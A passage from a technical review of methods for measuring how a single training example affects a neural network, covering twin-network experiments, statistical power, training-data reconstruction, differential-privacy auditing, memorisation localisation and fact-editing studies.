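Another replacement, or a tiny change to one weight, might alter a network as much as the chosen example did. A difference between twins is therefore evidence of that example's effect only if it stands out from the differences in the control pairs, which are made with these other changes. A researcher also has to check whether the effect repeats when training runs again with new seeds.

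Sometimes we only care about one particular network. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that most attribution methods predict how a newly trained network would behave on average, not how an existing one would have turned out with different data. It therefore holds all the randomness in training fixed, so that outputs vary only with the data. A deterministic twin pair also holds the randomness fixed, but measures the difference by training both networks, and the result applies only to that seed.

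### Ranking the example against random replacements

The simplest test needs no assumptions about how the noise is distributed. The researcher trains the original network, a twin with the chosen replacement, and 19 more twins that each have a different, randomly chosen example replaced. The researcher uses the same seed for all 21 runs, then measures how far each twin is from the original.

If the chosen example is no more influential than a random one, each of the 20 twins is equally likely to be the furthest away. The chosen one comes first with probability 1/20, so if it gives a larger difference than all 19 random replacements, p = 0.05. More generally, if k of the 19 random replacements give a difference at least as large,

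p = (1 + k)/20.

With 19 random replacements, p cannot fall below 0.05. Reaching 0.01 takes 99.

For a fair comparison, the random replacements should come from the batch in which the chosen example first appears.

The researcher also has to choose the measurement in advance. In a network with 32 layers, ranking the distance in each layer separately gives 32 chances of a false discovery. If the layers were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.05 by chance about 81% of the time. A better approach is to rescale the distances so that layers are comparable, take the largest distance for each twin, and rank those 20 numbers. This gives a single p-value however many layers there are.

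A high rank shows that the example is unusual, not that it has an effect. An ordinary example may change the network and still rank in the middle because other examples change it about as much.

### How many runs a small effect needs

Testing whether an effect repeats across seeds takes more runs. Suppose the measurement is the loss on one test image, and that it varies from seed to seed with standard deviation σ. Changing the example shifts the average loss by d·σ. To detect this shift, a researcher could train n networks on each dataset, all with independent seeds, and compare the two averages. The required number is about

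n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²/d².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for shifts in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a shift of size d four times out of five. For d = 0.2, n is about 392, so the experiment takes 784 training runs. Such a shift can be very small. ImageNet accuracy was found to have a standard deviation of 0.118 percentage points, so the shift would be about 0.024 points, or 12 images out of 50,000.

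Shared seeds can reduce the number of runs. If each seed trains one network on each dataset, the researcher can subtract one twin's loss from the other's, which removes whatever the seed did to both. Let ρ be the correlation between the twins' losses across seeds. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs becomes

n = 2·(1 − ρ)·(1.96 + 0.84)²/d².

| Correlation between twins | Pairs for a shift of 0.2σ | Pairs for a shift of 0.05σ |
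|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 39 | 628 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 3,140 |
| 0 | 392 | 6,279 |

With a correlation of 0.9, about 39 pairs are enough, which is a tenth of the runs that independent seeds require. Estimating the variance from so few pairs adds about two more. If training makes the networks in a pair as different as two unrelated networks, the correlation falls to zero and pairing no longer reduces the number of runs needed.

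The correlation depends on the experiment's design as well as the measurement. It is likely to be low when the changed example appears early in training from random weights, and higher when the twins are fine-tuned briefly from the same checkpoint. A rough estimate from a pilot experiment with 10 or 20 random-replacement pairs is enough to tell whether the full experiment needs dozens or hundreds of pairs.

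### Noise in the influence of single examples

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often the effect of one example can be distinguished from training noise. They used small training sets, 150 digits from three classes of MNIST and 500 images from CIFAR-10, so that they could remove every example in turn. For each removal, they trained ten networks with the example and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then tested whether the removal had changed the loss on each test image, covering 135,000 pairs of training and test images on MNIST and 250,000 on CIFAR-10.

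For a network with two layers, the average p-values were:

| What varied between runs | MNIST, three classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batches only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

When the starting weights varied, noise hid most effects. Keeping the starting weights fixed made the effects much clearer on MNIST but helped little on CIFAR-10. Larger networks were noisier. On MNIST with only the batches varying, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer fine-tuned with an adapter.

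These p-values are more useful for comparing conditions than as exact probabilities. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 means that the p-values are too high in at least some cases. The test estimates the noise by comparing every network trained with the example to every network trained without it, including those with different starting weights, so it loses the advantage of pairing. But it also treats the 2,500 comparisons between two groups of 50 checkpoints as independent, which exaggerates significance.

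In most of the experiments, some pairs of training and test images did show a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attribution only for those pairs. They also warn that a stable estimate does not mean the effect is stable. On MNIST with varied starting weights, for example, one shortcut, the cosine similarity between the two examples' gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003, while retraining gave 0.331. None of the shortcuts they tested predicted the average effect measured by retraining. However, those averages came from only ten runs per dataset and were noisy, so even a perfect prediction might have matched them poorly.

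### Comparing distributions of trained networks

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as a draw from a distribution. Their approach, distributional data attribution, defines an example's effect as the difference between the distributions of networks trained with it and without it. A related quantity, leave-one-out distinguishability, is a statistical distance between the outputs of such networks.

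A researcher can measure the difference between the distributions by the change in the average, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which also reflects other changes in shape. If each run produces one number and both sets have the same number of runs, the researcher can compute the Wasserstein distance by sorting each set, pairing the results in order, and taking the square root of the average squared gap. Suppose three runs with the example give 4, 5 and 6, and three without it give 2, 5 and 8. The averages are equal, but the Wasserstein distance is √(8/3), or about 1.6.

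Even two samples from the same distribution have a Wasserstein distance above zero, so the measured distance must also be compared with a baseline. The researcher can pool the results, randomly split them into two groups many times, and count how often the distance between the groups is at least as large as the observed distance. If the twins share seeds, the researcher should instead randomly choose whether to swap the two results within each pair.

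Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether removing one training example has a detectable effect. They trained a network with three hidden layers on UCI Concrete, a public dataset, to predict the strength of concrete from eight numbers. Then they removed single examples, retrained for the same number of steps, and recorded the output for one fixed query. They compared the results with predictions from unrolled differentiation, the method that uses the original training run to calculate the weight difference.

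In individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. The output distributions for different removed examples overlapped almost completely. But their averages differed slightly, and the correlation between predicted and actual averages approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. All the seeds were independent, so the result did not depend on keeping the twins' training runs aligned.

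Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that earlier leave-one-out retraining results were too noisy to be a fair test of influence functions, and their experiment supports this for a small network and one query. Earlier researchers had blamed influence functions for the poor agreement with retraining. In a larger network with more data, the shift from one example would probably be smaller relative to the noise, so detecting it would take more runs.

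As in the small regression problem described earlier, the choice of summary changes which data look influential. In another experiment, they chose 20 random subsets, each a tenth of the data, and trained 50 networks without each one. They then ranked the subsets by how much removing them changed the results. Rankings by the change in the average and by the Wasserstein distance shared 47% of their top two subsets on the concrete data and 54% on MNIST. Rankings by the average and by the variance shared only 8% and 11%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Measurement error may explain part of this low overlap, since a variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about 20%.

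Distributional attribution can also avoid retraining. The researcher trains many networks on the full dataset, estimates how removing the example would change each network's weights, and adds that change to the weights. The shifted networks approximate ones trained without the example. Because the method moves every network only slightly, it cannot represent a change in how often training ends in one basin rather than another.

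### Recovering the example from the weights

A more demanding test is to try to recover the changed example from the trained network. If this works, the weights must contain information about that particular example. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) assume an adversary who has the network's weights, the training procedure and every training example except one. This is unrealistic for an attacker but close to the position of a researcher with twin networks.

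If a constant is fitted to five numbers by least squares, it equals their mean, so one missing number can be recovered from the fit and the other four. If the four are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the fit is 3, all five must add up to 15, so the missing number is 5. A missing point can be recovered from a least-squares line in a similar way, because the errors add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by the inputs. Suppose the line is 0.5 + 0.5x and the known points are (0, 0) and (1, 2). The line predicts 0.5 and 1, so the errors, measured as prediction minus actual value, are 0.5 and −1. If one point is missing, its error must be 0.5 and its input must be 2, which makes it (2, 1).

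- The known errors add up to −0.5, so the missing point has an error of 0.5.
- The known errors multiplied by their inputs add up to −1, so the missing input times 0.5 is 1, and the input is 2.
- The line predicts 1.5 at x = 2, which is 0.5 too high, so the missing point is (2, 1).

Balle and colleagues prove that such an exact solution exists for a broad class of models, including logistic regression, if the model has a constant term and training reaches the minimum. It works whether the model generalises well or overfits.

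Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained another network, the reconstructor, to produce the extra image from a network's weights. To create its training data, they took thousands of other images and, for each one, trained a network on the known data plus that image. Each network's training set differed from the target's only in the extra image. They then applied the reconstructor to 1,000 target networks whose extra images it had never seen.

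The targets were small classifiers, with about 8,000 weights for MNIST and 55,000 for CIFAR-10. All of them trained from the same known starting weights and used the full dataset at every step. Balle and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if its mean squared error per pixel was lower than that of the closest image the adversary already had:

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
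| Closest image already available | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Only the target's outputs on a few hundred images | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Target uses ReLU | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Unknown starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The standard attack succeeded on both datasets, and on MNIST the outputs alone were nearly as useful as the weights. Raising the number of known CIFAR-10 images from 5,000 to 50,000 did not protect the missing one. However, the attack needed about 8,000 twins for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10 before its average reconstruction was better than the closest available image. ReLU networks were harder to attack, which Balle and colleagues attribute to the many weights that receive no gradient from the target image.

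The attack failed completely without the starting weights, even when it was trained on 5 million networks, with 500 different initialisations for each of 10,000 images. Random batches weakened the attack less. If the adversary knew the order of the data, reconstruction worked even with small batches. If the adversary didn't know the order, reconstruction still worked at a learning rate of 0.01 but became much harder at 0.2, probably because the networks then reached more varied minima.

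Balle and colleagues looked for the reason with a simpler test. They trained 1,000 networks with and without one target image and compared the losses on that image. The two groups of losses did not overlap when all the networks had the same starting weights, but overlapped almost completely when the starting weights differed. This is the clearest demonstration of how much shared initialisation can help a twin study, although it comes from small networks trained without random batches. The only noise in the first comparison was GPU rounding, so the separation does not show that the image would have the same effect from other starting weights.

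The example may still have had an average effect despite the near-complete overlap. As the concrete experiment showed, averaging hundreds of runs can reveal a shift that is invisible in any one of them, but the adversary has only one network.

Balle and colleagues also trained a digit classifier to over 92% accuracy before adding the target image to further training. They found larger reconstruction errors than when training started from random weights. They suggest that a network close to convergence depends less on new examples, which would also make single-example effects harder to find after fine-tuning.

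### What later reconstruction work added

Some information about the training data cannot be recovered by any method. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives the example of a line fitted to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The fitted line is y = x, which is also the line fitted to (1, 1) and (2, 2). An adversary who knows the point (1, 1) therefore learns only that the other point is on the line. The exact solution for the missing input is undefined here because every error is zero, so computing it means dividing zero by zero.

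Wynne proves a more general version. Many attacks search for data whose gradients cancel at the final weights, as the real training data's gradients do at a minimum. These attacks can recover only features that affect the gradients. A network that uses more features therefore exposes more of them, which fits earlier findings that wider networks are easier to attack.

Other researchers compare networks before and after removing an example. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) showed that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example can completely reveal the deleted example, even to someone who sees only its outputs. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) studied simple models retrained without one example. It estimated the deleted example's gradient from the change in the weights, then used that gradient to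 recover the example, producing recognisable CIFAR-10 images.

*TRACE* (2026) extends the comparison to language models. Its adversary has the weights from before and after some text was removed, but none of the training data. The method picks candidate tokens by how their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, changed. It then builds sentences from these tokens, keeping the highest-scoring ones at each step. The models had gone through approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights to imitate retraining. The traces this leaves may differ from those between real twins, which go through many more training steps after the change.

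### Differential privacy as a limit on every test

A training procedure can guarantee that no such test works well. Any test for an example amounts to a set S of networks for which the answer is "the example was in the data". The inequality that defines differential privacy then limits how often the test can detect the example:

detection ≤ e^ε · (false alarms) + τ.

With ε = 1, τ = 0 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate cannot exceed 2.718 × 5%, or about 13.6%. This limit applies to any test based on weights, activations or outputs, however much computation it uses, because all such tests start from the same trained network.

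The guarantee also applies with the roles of the datasets reversed, which gives another limit when ε is large: detection ≤ 1 − (1 − false alarms − τ)/e^ε. The lower of the two limits applies. For 5% false alarms and τ = 0:

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 4 | 98.3% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% |

A guarantee with ε = 4 therefore rules out almost nothing for a test of this kind. It can still prevent reconstruction, which requires finding the right example among many. Balle and colleagues prove that if the best blind guess succeeds with probability κ, no attack on the network can succeed with probability above κ·e^ε (for τ = 0). With a million equally likely candidates and ε = 4, this bound is about 0.005%. In their experiments, even large values of ε prevented reconstruction with little loss of accuracy. At strong privacy settings, the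 reconstructor produced realistic digits that were completely wrong, so a realistic image is not evidence that reconstruction succeeded.

Such a guarantee usually comes from DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the total at every step. The limit assumes that the tester doesn't know this noise. A researcher who gives both twins the same noise can subtract it and see the effect of the changed example.

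The limit also applies to only one network. For k networks trained on the same data with independent noise, ε becomes kε. With ε = 1, examining four such networks raises the limit from 13.6% to 98.3%. An experiment with hundreds of runs can therefore detect an average effect that no test could reliably detect in a single network.

### Auditing with inserted examples

The same inequality works in reverse. If a test detects an example more often than a claimed ε allows, the claim is false. The measured rates give a lower limit:

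ε ≥ ln((detection − τ)/false alarms).

If a test detects the changed example 40% of the time and raises false alarms 5% of the time, then ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. Auditors use such tests to find errors in privacy software and to see how much of the theoretical leakage occurs in practice. They usually insert canaries, which are unusual examples designed to be easy to detect.

The direct approach is to train many networks with a canary and many without it, as a twin experiment with independent seeds. The number of runs limits what the audit can prove. Even if a test made no mistakes in 1,000 runs of each kind, the true error rates could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the audit could not establish an ε above about 5.8. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes an earlier method that needed thousands of training runs.

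An audit can instead use a single training run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes the two standard procedures. In the first, from Steinke and colleagues (2023), the auditor prepares many canaries and includes a random selection of them in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which ones were included and may skip doubtful cases. In the second, from Mahloujifar and colleagues (2024), the canaries come in sets, exactly one from each set goes into the training data, and the auditor guesses which.

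If each canary has an even chance of inclusion and τ = 0, each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) chance of being right, which is 73% for ε = 1. If 90 out of 100 guesses are right, ε is almost certainly larger than 1. The test saves work by changing hundreds of examples at once, so the result describes how detectable the canaries are as a group. It does not isolate the effect of any one canary, and the canaries may interfere with each other.

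Much recent work tries to make these audits more sensitive. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the canaries by gradient descent. *Let's Ask Gauss* proves that a canary's score after many noisy steps approximately follows a normal distribution, and uses this to get a tighter result from one run.

The measured limits can still be far below the guarantee. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with ε between 1 and 10. At ε = 10, two kinds of optimised canary were clearly easier to detect than random or mislabelled images, but in one comparison the lower limits averaged only 0.72 and 0.98 over 15 runs. At ε = 1, they were close to zero for every kind of canary, and results varied widely from run to run. A low result might mean that the network leaks less than the theory allows, or that the audit was too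 weak to find the leak.

*PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software framework for privacy audits, offers a method that resamples the canaries to get a confidence interval at each detection threshold, then reports the highest upper end of those intervals. This is a cautious estimate of the risk, not a proven lower limit on ε.

Canaries, like inserted markers, may not represent ordinary data. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a defence on CIFAR-10 with 500 mislabelled canaries. The defence filtered out about 75% of them, which greatly reduced the measured ε. An ordinary image that passes the filter could still affect the network, and an audit based on mislabelled images would give little information about that effect.

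## Where one example's effect ends up and how far it spreads

If an adversary can reconstruct an image from a network's weights, training on that image must have left a trace in them. The trace may change the output on many inputs even if it is confined to a few weights, or on only one input even if it is spread over the whole network. Researchers therefore use different methods to study where the trace is and how many inputs it affects.

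### Memorised images

Wrong labels make memorisation easy to detect. If a cat is mislabelled "truck" in the training data and the network answers "truck", it has memorised that image, because it could not have learned the answer from the other images. Several earlier studies had concluded that this memorisation happens in the last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested this on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They gave random wrong labels to 10% of the training images, so each network memorised thousands of images together over 50 epochs.

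The mislabelled tenth of the images contributed about as much to the gradient's length as all the other images combined, and no layer received an unusual share of that contribution. While the network was memorising the wrong labels, the two groups pulled the weights in roughly opposite directions, with the cosine similarity between their average gradients mostly below −0.75 in every layer.

Maini and colleagues then reset one layer of a trained network to its starting weights and retrained that layer alone, using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Because the layer was retrained without those images, the other layers must have held enough information about them to recover the wrong labels. A failure to recover them would be weaker evidence about where the information was held,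 because retraining might have reached a different solution.

Maini and colleagues switched off neurons one at a time (whole channels in convolutional layers) until the network's prediction for an image changed. At each step, they chose the neuron that mattered most to that image and least to the others. In tests on 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered over several layers.

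A low count shows that a memory is fragile, but it does not show that those five neurons contain it. A mislabelled image may sit closer to the boundary between two classes, so less damage is enough to change the answer. The retraining experiment also suggests redundancy, since the network could recover the wrong labels after losing a whole layer, once a new layer had adapted to the rest.

Training can also store the memory of an example in chosen neurons. In Maini and colleagues' example-tied dropout, some neurons in each layer are always active, while each image has a few others that switch on only when that image is in the batch. Switching off all the image-specific neurons after training on CIFAR-10 cut accuracy on the mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the correctly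 labelled images that the network then got wrong were ambiguous or unusual. The method could confine a changed example's effect to known neurons, but that location would result from the method, just as the low rank of an adapter's update results from using an adapter.

Results from other data don't point to one location either. Maini and colleagues could retrain any layer without losing the memorised answers for unusual but correctly labelled images. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) used wrong labels in 12 text-classification tasks and found that the layers involved depended on the task. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, concludes that memorisation can be localised but finds no clear consensus on the specifics.

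### Information in the weights and in the outputs

Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021) came closer to a twin experiment in *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information*. They trained networks on sets of 1,000 images, with and without individual examples, to estimate how much information each example adds that the others don't.

Deterministic training gives a single list of weights for each dataset, and the usual information measure, the KL divergence, is infinite between two different single points. Harutyunyan and colleagues get around this by imagining a little random noise, with covariance Σ, added to the trained weights. The example's information in the weights is then

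½·δᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

where δ is the weight difference between the twins. Its information in the outputs is the average squared difference between the twins' outputs, divided by 2σ², where σ² is the variance of noise added to the outputs. For a small δ, this is about δᵀFδ/(2σ²), where F is the Fisher matrix.

The two measures can locate the same effect in different places because a small change in an important weight can affect the outputs more than a large change elsewhere, as with the Fisher-weighted distance described earlier. The weights that differ most between the twins may therefore not be the ones that most affect how their answers differ.

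Most examples carried little unique information. Mislabelled examples and examples from rare classes carried more on average. An example's score also depended on the network. Scores for the same examples correlated at about 0.36 between different initialisations and about 0.45 between two architectures.

### Memorised paragraphs

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-Neo 125M, a language model with 125 million weights, for memorised text by giving it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. It reproduced 442 paragraphs exactly, including newsletter sign-up forms and trademark notices. The most frequent paragraph in the collection occurred 40,382 times in the training data, so the results concern text that may have appeared many times in training.

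Stoehr and colleagues compared a model's gradients on memorised paragraphs with its gradients on others, and found relatively more gradient in the lower layers for the memorised ones. They had no second network trained without the memorised paragraphs to compare against. To test whether the gradients could locate the weights responsible for the memorisation, they trained the model to forget a memorised paragraph while a KL penalty discouraged changes to its output on other paragraphs. Updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps, erased more of the memorised text and did less damage elsewhere than updating all the weights, while updating a random 0.1% did not work.

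One attention head that stood out, in a low layer, attended mainly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and how common a token was. Rare tokens also mattered to the output. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, reduced the exact match from 50 tokens to 5. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words to look it up. But swapping activations between the original and altered paragraphs pointed to other components, so which components seemed important depended partly on the method.

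### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

The experiment on forgetting relies on the assumption that if changing certain weights removes a memory, those weights stored it. Research on editing facts in neural networks has challenged this assumption the most.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

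1. Run the prompt normally and record all the activations.
2. Add noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model becomes less likely to answer "Seattle".
3. Add the noise again, but restore one recorded activation and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring one activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points. The effect came mostly from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Their contribution at this token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

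Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the network processes its last token. They tested this by writing new facts into one such layer with a method called ROME. If k is the layer's internal activation for the subject and v is an output that leads to the new answer, ROME changes the weight matrix W to

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk)/((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

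The change has rank one, like a gradient step on a single token. The matrix C records which activations are common in ordinary text, and using its inverse reduces the edit's effect on them. Suppose k = (1, 1) and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit then changes the output for the common activation (1, 0) by 20% as much as it changes the output for k, compared with 50% without C. On a set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

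*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) then compared tracing and editing fact by fact. The study traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already got right, and edited each at several layers. If tracing finds the layer that holds a fact, editing should work best there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

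One reason for caution is that ROME almost always worked. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a known fact or strengthening it. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. The link between tracing and edit success was clearest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

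Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, though only some happen to. Tracing shows where information passes during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can override it. Meng and colleagues had also guessed that any middle layer could hold any fact, so the dispute is mainly about using a trace to choose which layer to edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the reverse question, whether a successful edit is evidence about location. For twins, an edit that imitates the changed example's effect does not show that training put the effect in the same place.

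### Transplanting weights from one network to another

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) copy selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original to test whether those weights carry the new knowledge. Swapping weights changes only what a component does with its incoming activations, whereas swapping activations, as in causal tracing, also overwrites everything that earlier layers have contributed at that point.

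The transplant can use different weights for different tokens. For the prompt "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", the model might use the fine-tuned weights only for the tokens in "Brad Pitt" and the original weights for the rest. Later tokens can still attend to the values that the fine-tuned weights produced at the name.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights, on 1,000 made-up film records. Each record appeared in about ten differently worded texts, and training lasted ten epochs, so each fact could affect the weights dozens of times. They counted an answer as correct if the right co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

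| Where the model used fine-tuned weights | Result |
|---|---|
| The first actor's name and the last token of the prompt | Nearly the full performance of the fine-tuned model |
| Only the first actor's name | Enough for some models and prompts |
| Only the last token | Enough for some prompts in Gemma and Llama; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Everywhere except the name and the last token | Close to zero |

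The results show two routes to a new fact. In the "enrichment" route, the model adds information about the co-star while it processes the first actor's name, and the original weights can then pass that information on. This resembles the mechanism Meng and colleagues proposed. In the "recall" route, the model retrieves the fact at the last token, even if the original weights processed the name and added nothing new.

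Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, in which a model trained only on "A starred with B" usually fails to learn that B starred with A, to find the components behind recall. They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order, so it learned the task's format but not the answers in the tested direction. They trained a second model on both orders, then transplanted weights from it into the first model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, transplanting just the feed-forward layers and the matrix that writes attention's output worked nearly as well as transplanting all the attention and feed-forward weights. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. The rest of the attention mechanism needed training on the task, but not on the particular fact.

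Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, each with five rewritten versions. The same two positions mattered, although either route alone was weaker. Gentler fine-tuning with unrelated text mixed in also weakened the separate routes. Some transplants made the model predict common words such as "the" instead, so a transplant may fail because the mixed weights work badly together rather than because the information is elsewhere.

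The method works on twins without modification. A researcher can transplant one layer at a time from the twin trained on an inserted marker into the twin trained without it, and record the score of the marker's answer. Doing the same between the networks of a perturbed pair would show how much the score changes for reasons unrelated to the marker.

### Susceptibilities

A transplant requires two trained networks, but Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use only one to estimate how each component would respond to a small shift in the data. They call this response a susceptibility.

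Suppose a fraction h of the training distribution moves towards some other data, which can be a single token in its context. As in Bayesian influence functions, a random walk near the network's weights stands in for training. For a component C, such as one attention head, let φ be the rise in the average loss when C's weights move and all the others stay fixed. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ, where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. For a single example z, it equals

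χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ(z) − L),

where L is the average loss and the covariance is over the random walk. Nobody has to retrain the network with the shifted data. Adding one example to n others corresponds to an h of about 1/n, so the predicted change in the average of φ is about βχ.

Baker and colleagues compare each value with the component's average. A below-average value suggests that the component helps predict the token, because changes to its weights that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely. An above-average value suggests that the component works against predicting it.

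A susceptibility does not measure how far an example moves the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight at its minimum, where the average loss has curvature H and the example's loss has curvature k. If the weight varies around that minimum with a normal distribution of variance s², then χ = −½H(k − H)s⁴. The example's gradient does not appear in this formula, so an example with a large gradient but average curvature (k = H) has a susceptibility of zero.

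Baker and colleagues tested the method on a small two-layer, attention-only transformer with 3 million weights. They measured each of its 16 heads on 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text and code. In both layers, a single pattern shared by the heads accounted for over 95% of the variation. The smaller patterns separated the heads by function. One group, for example, handled pairs of tokens that recur in a text.

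Researchers have also used susceptibilities to change networks as well as interpret them. *Patterning* (2026) uses them to connect data shifts towards single tokens with changes in a network's internal structure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) defines them for a single preference example (a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one) and applies them to biased reward models. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also measures responses around data distributions other than the one used for training. But a susceptibility predicts only the effect of very small data shifts, using weights near one solution. Like unrolled differentiation, it cannot predict what happens when twins end up in different minima.

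### How a step on one example changes the output on another

The reach of an example depends on which other inputs rely on the weights it moves. A small step on z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), so the loss on another example x changes by about

−η·∇ℓ(x)·∇ℓ(z).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning z also lowers the loss on x. If they are perpendicular, the loss on x doesn't change at first, and if they point in opposite directions, it rises. For example, if the gradients are (3, 4) for z and (4, 3) for x, their inner product is 24, so one step on z with a learning rate of 0.001 lowers the loss on x by about 0.024. If the gradient for x is (4, −3) instead, the inner product is zero.

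In a linear layer, a token with input a and output gradient e has weight gradient eaᵀ. The inner product of this gradient with another token's gradient, e′bᵀ, is (a·b)(e·e′). Two tokens therefore affect each other's loss through this layer only if their input activations overlap and their output gradients do too.

This holds for one step, and later training can change the effect completely. Take a linear model with output w·x that has learned weights (1, 0) from the input (1, 0) with target 1. One twin also trains on a new example, the input (0.8, 0.6) with target 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The table shows how much the new example changes the output on four inputs.

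| Input | Inner product with the new input | Change after one step | Change after learning both examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), the new example | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0), the old example | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.33 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

After one step, the change in the output for each input is proportional to that input's inner product with the new example. But the step also makes the answer to the old example wrong, and further training corrects it. The twins end with a weight difference of (0, 1/3), which lies along the only direction that leaves the answer to the old example unchanged. The output for the input perpendicular to the new example, which was unaffected at first, ends up changing more than the output for the new example itself.

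Harutyunyan and colleagues calculate this correction for neural networks by treating the gradients of the outputs as fixed throughout training. Their formula combines the inner products between the test input and the training inputs with the inverse of the matrix of inner products among the training inputs. For ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, the predicted sizes of the output changes had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.90 with the sizes measured by leave-one-out retraining. For a small convolutional network trained from random weights, the correlation was 0.03, because the gradients change too much during training for a calculation based on their initial values to work.

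### Which predictions change

In *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, He and Su (2020) measured the effect of one step by updating a classifier on a single example and dividing the change in its prediction on another input by the change on the example itself. In a linear classifier, this ratio can be large even for very different inputs. For example, an update on (1, 0) changes the output on (10, 1) ten times as much as the output on (1, 0). In networks with nonlinear activations, an update had little effect on dissimilar inputs, which He and Su call local elasticity. They also used the ratio to measure similarity when grouping images. Their experiments cover only one update, and further training can move the effect elsewhere, as the linear example above shows.

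Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, studied the effect after training. They calculated this distance between output distributions with Gaussian processes, which treat the outputs on any set of inputs as jointly normal, so they didn't need to train any networks. They could search for the input that reveals the most about the changed example, which was often the example itself, and the search could reconstruct the example. This supports testing twins on the changed example first, although the (0, 1) row of the table shows that another input can change more.

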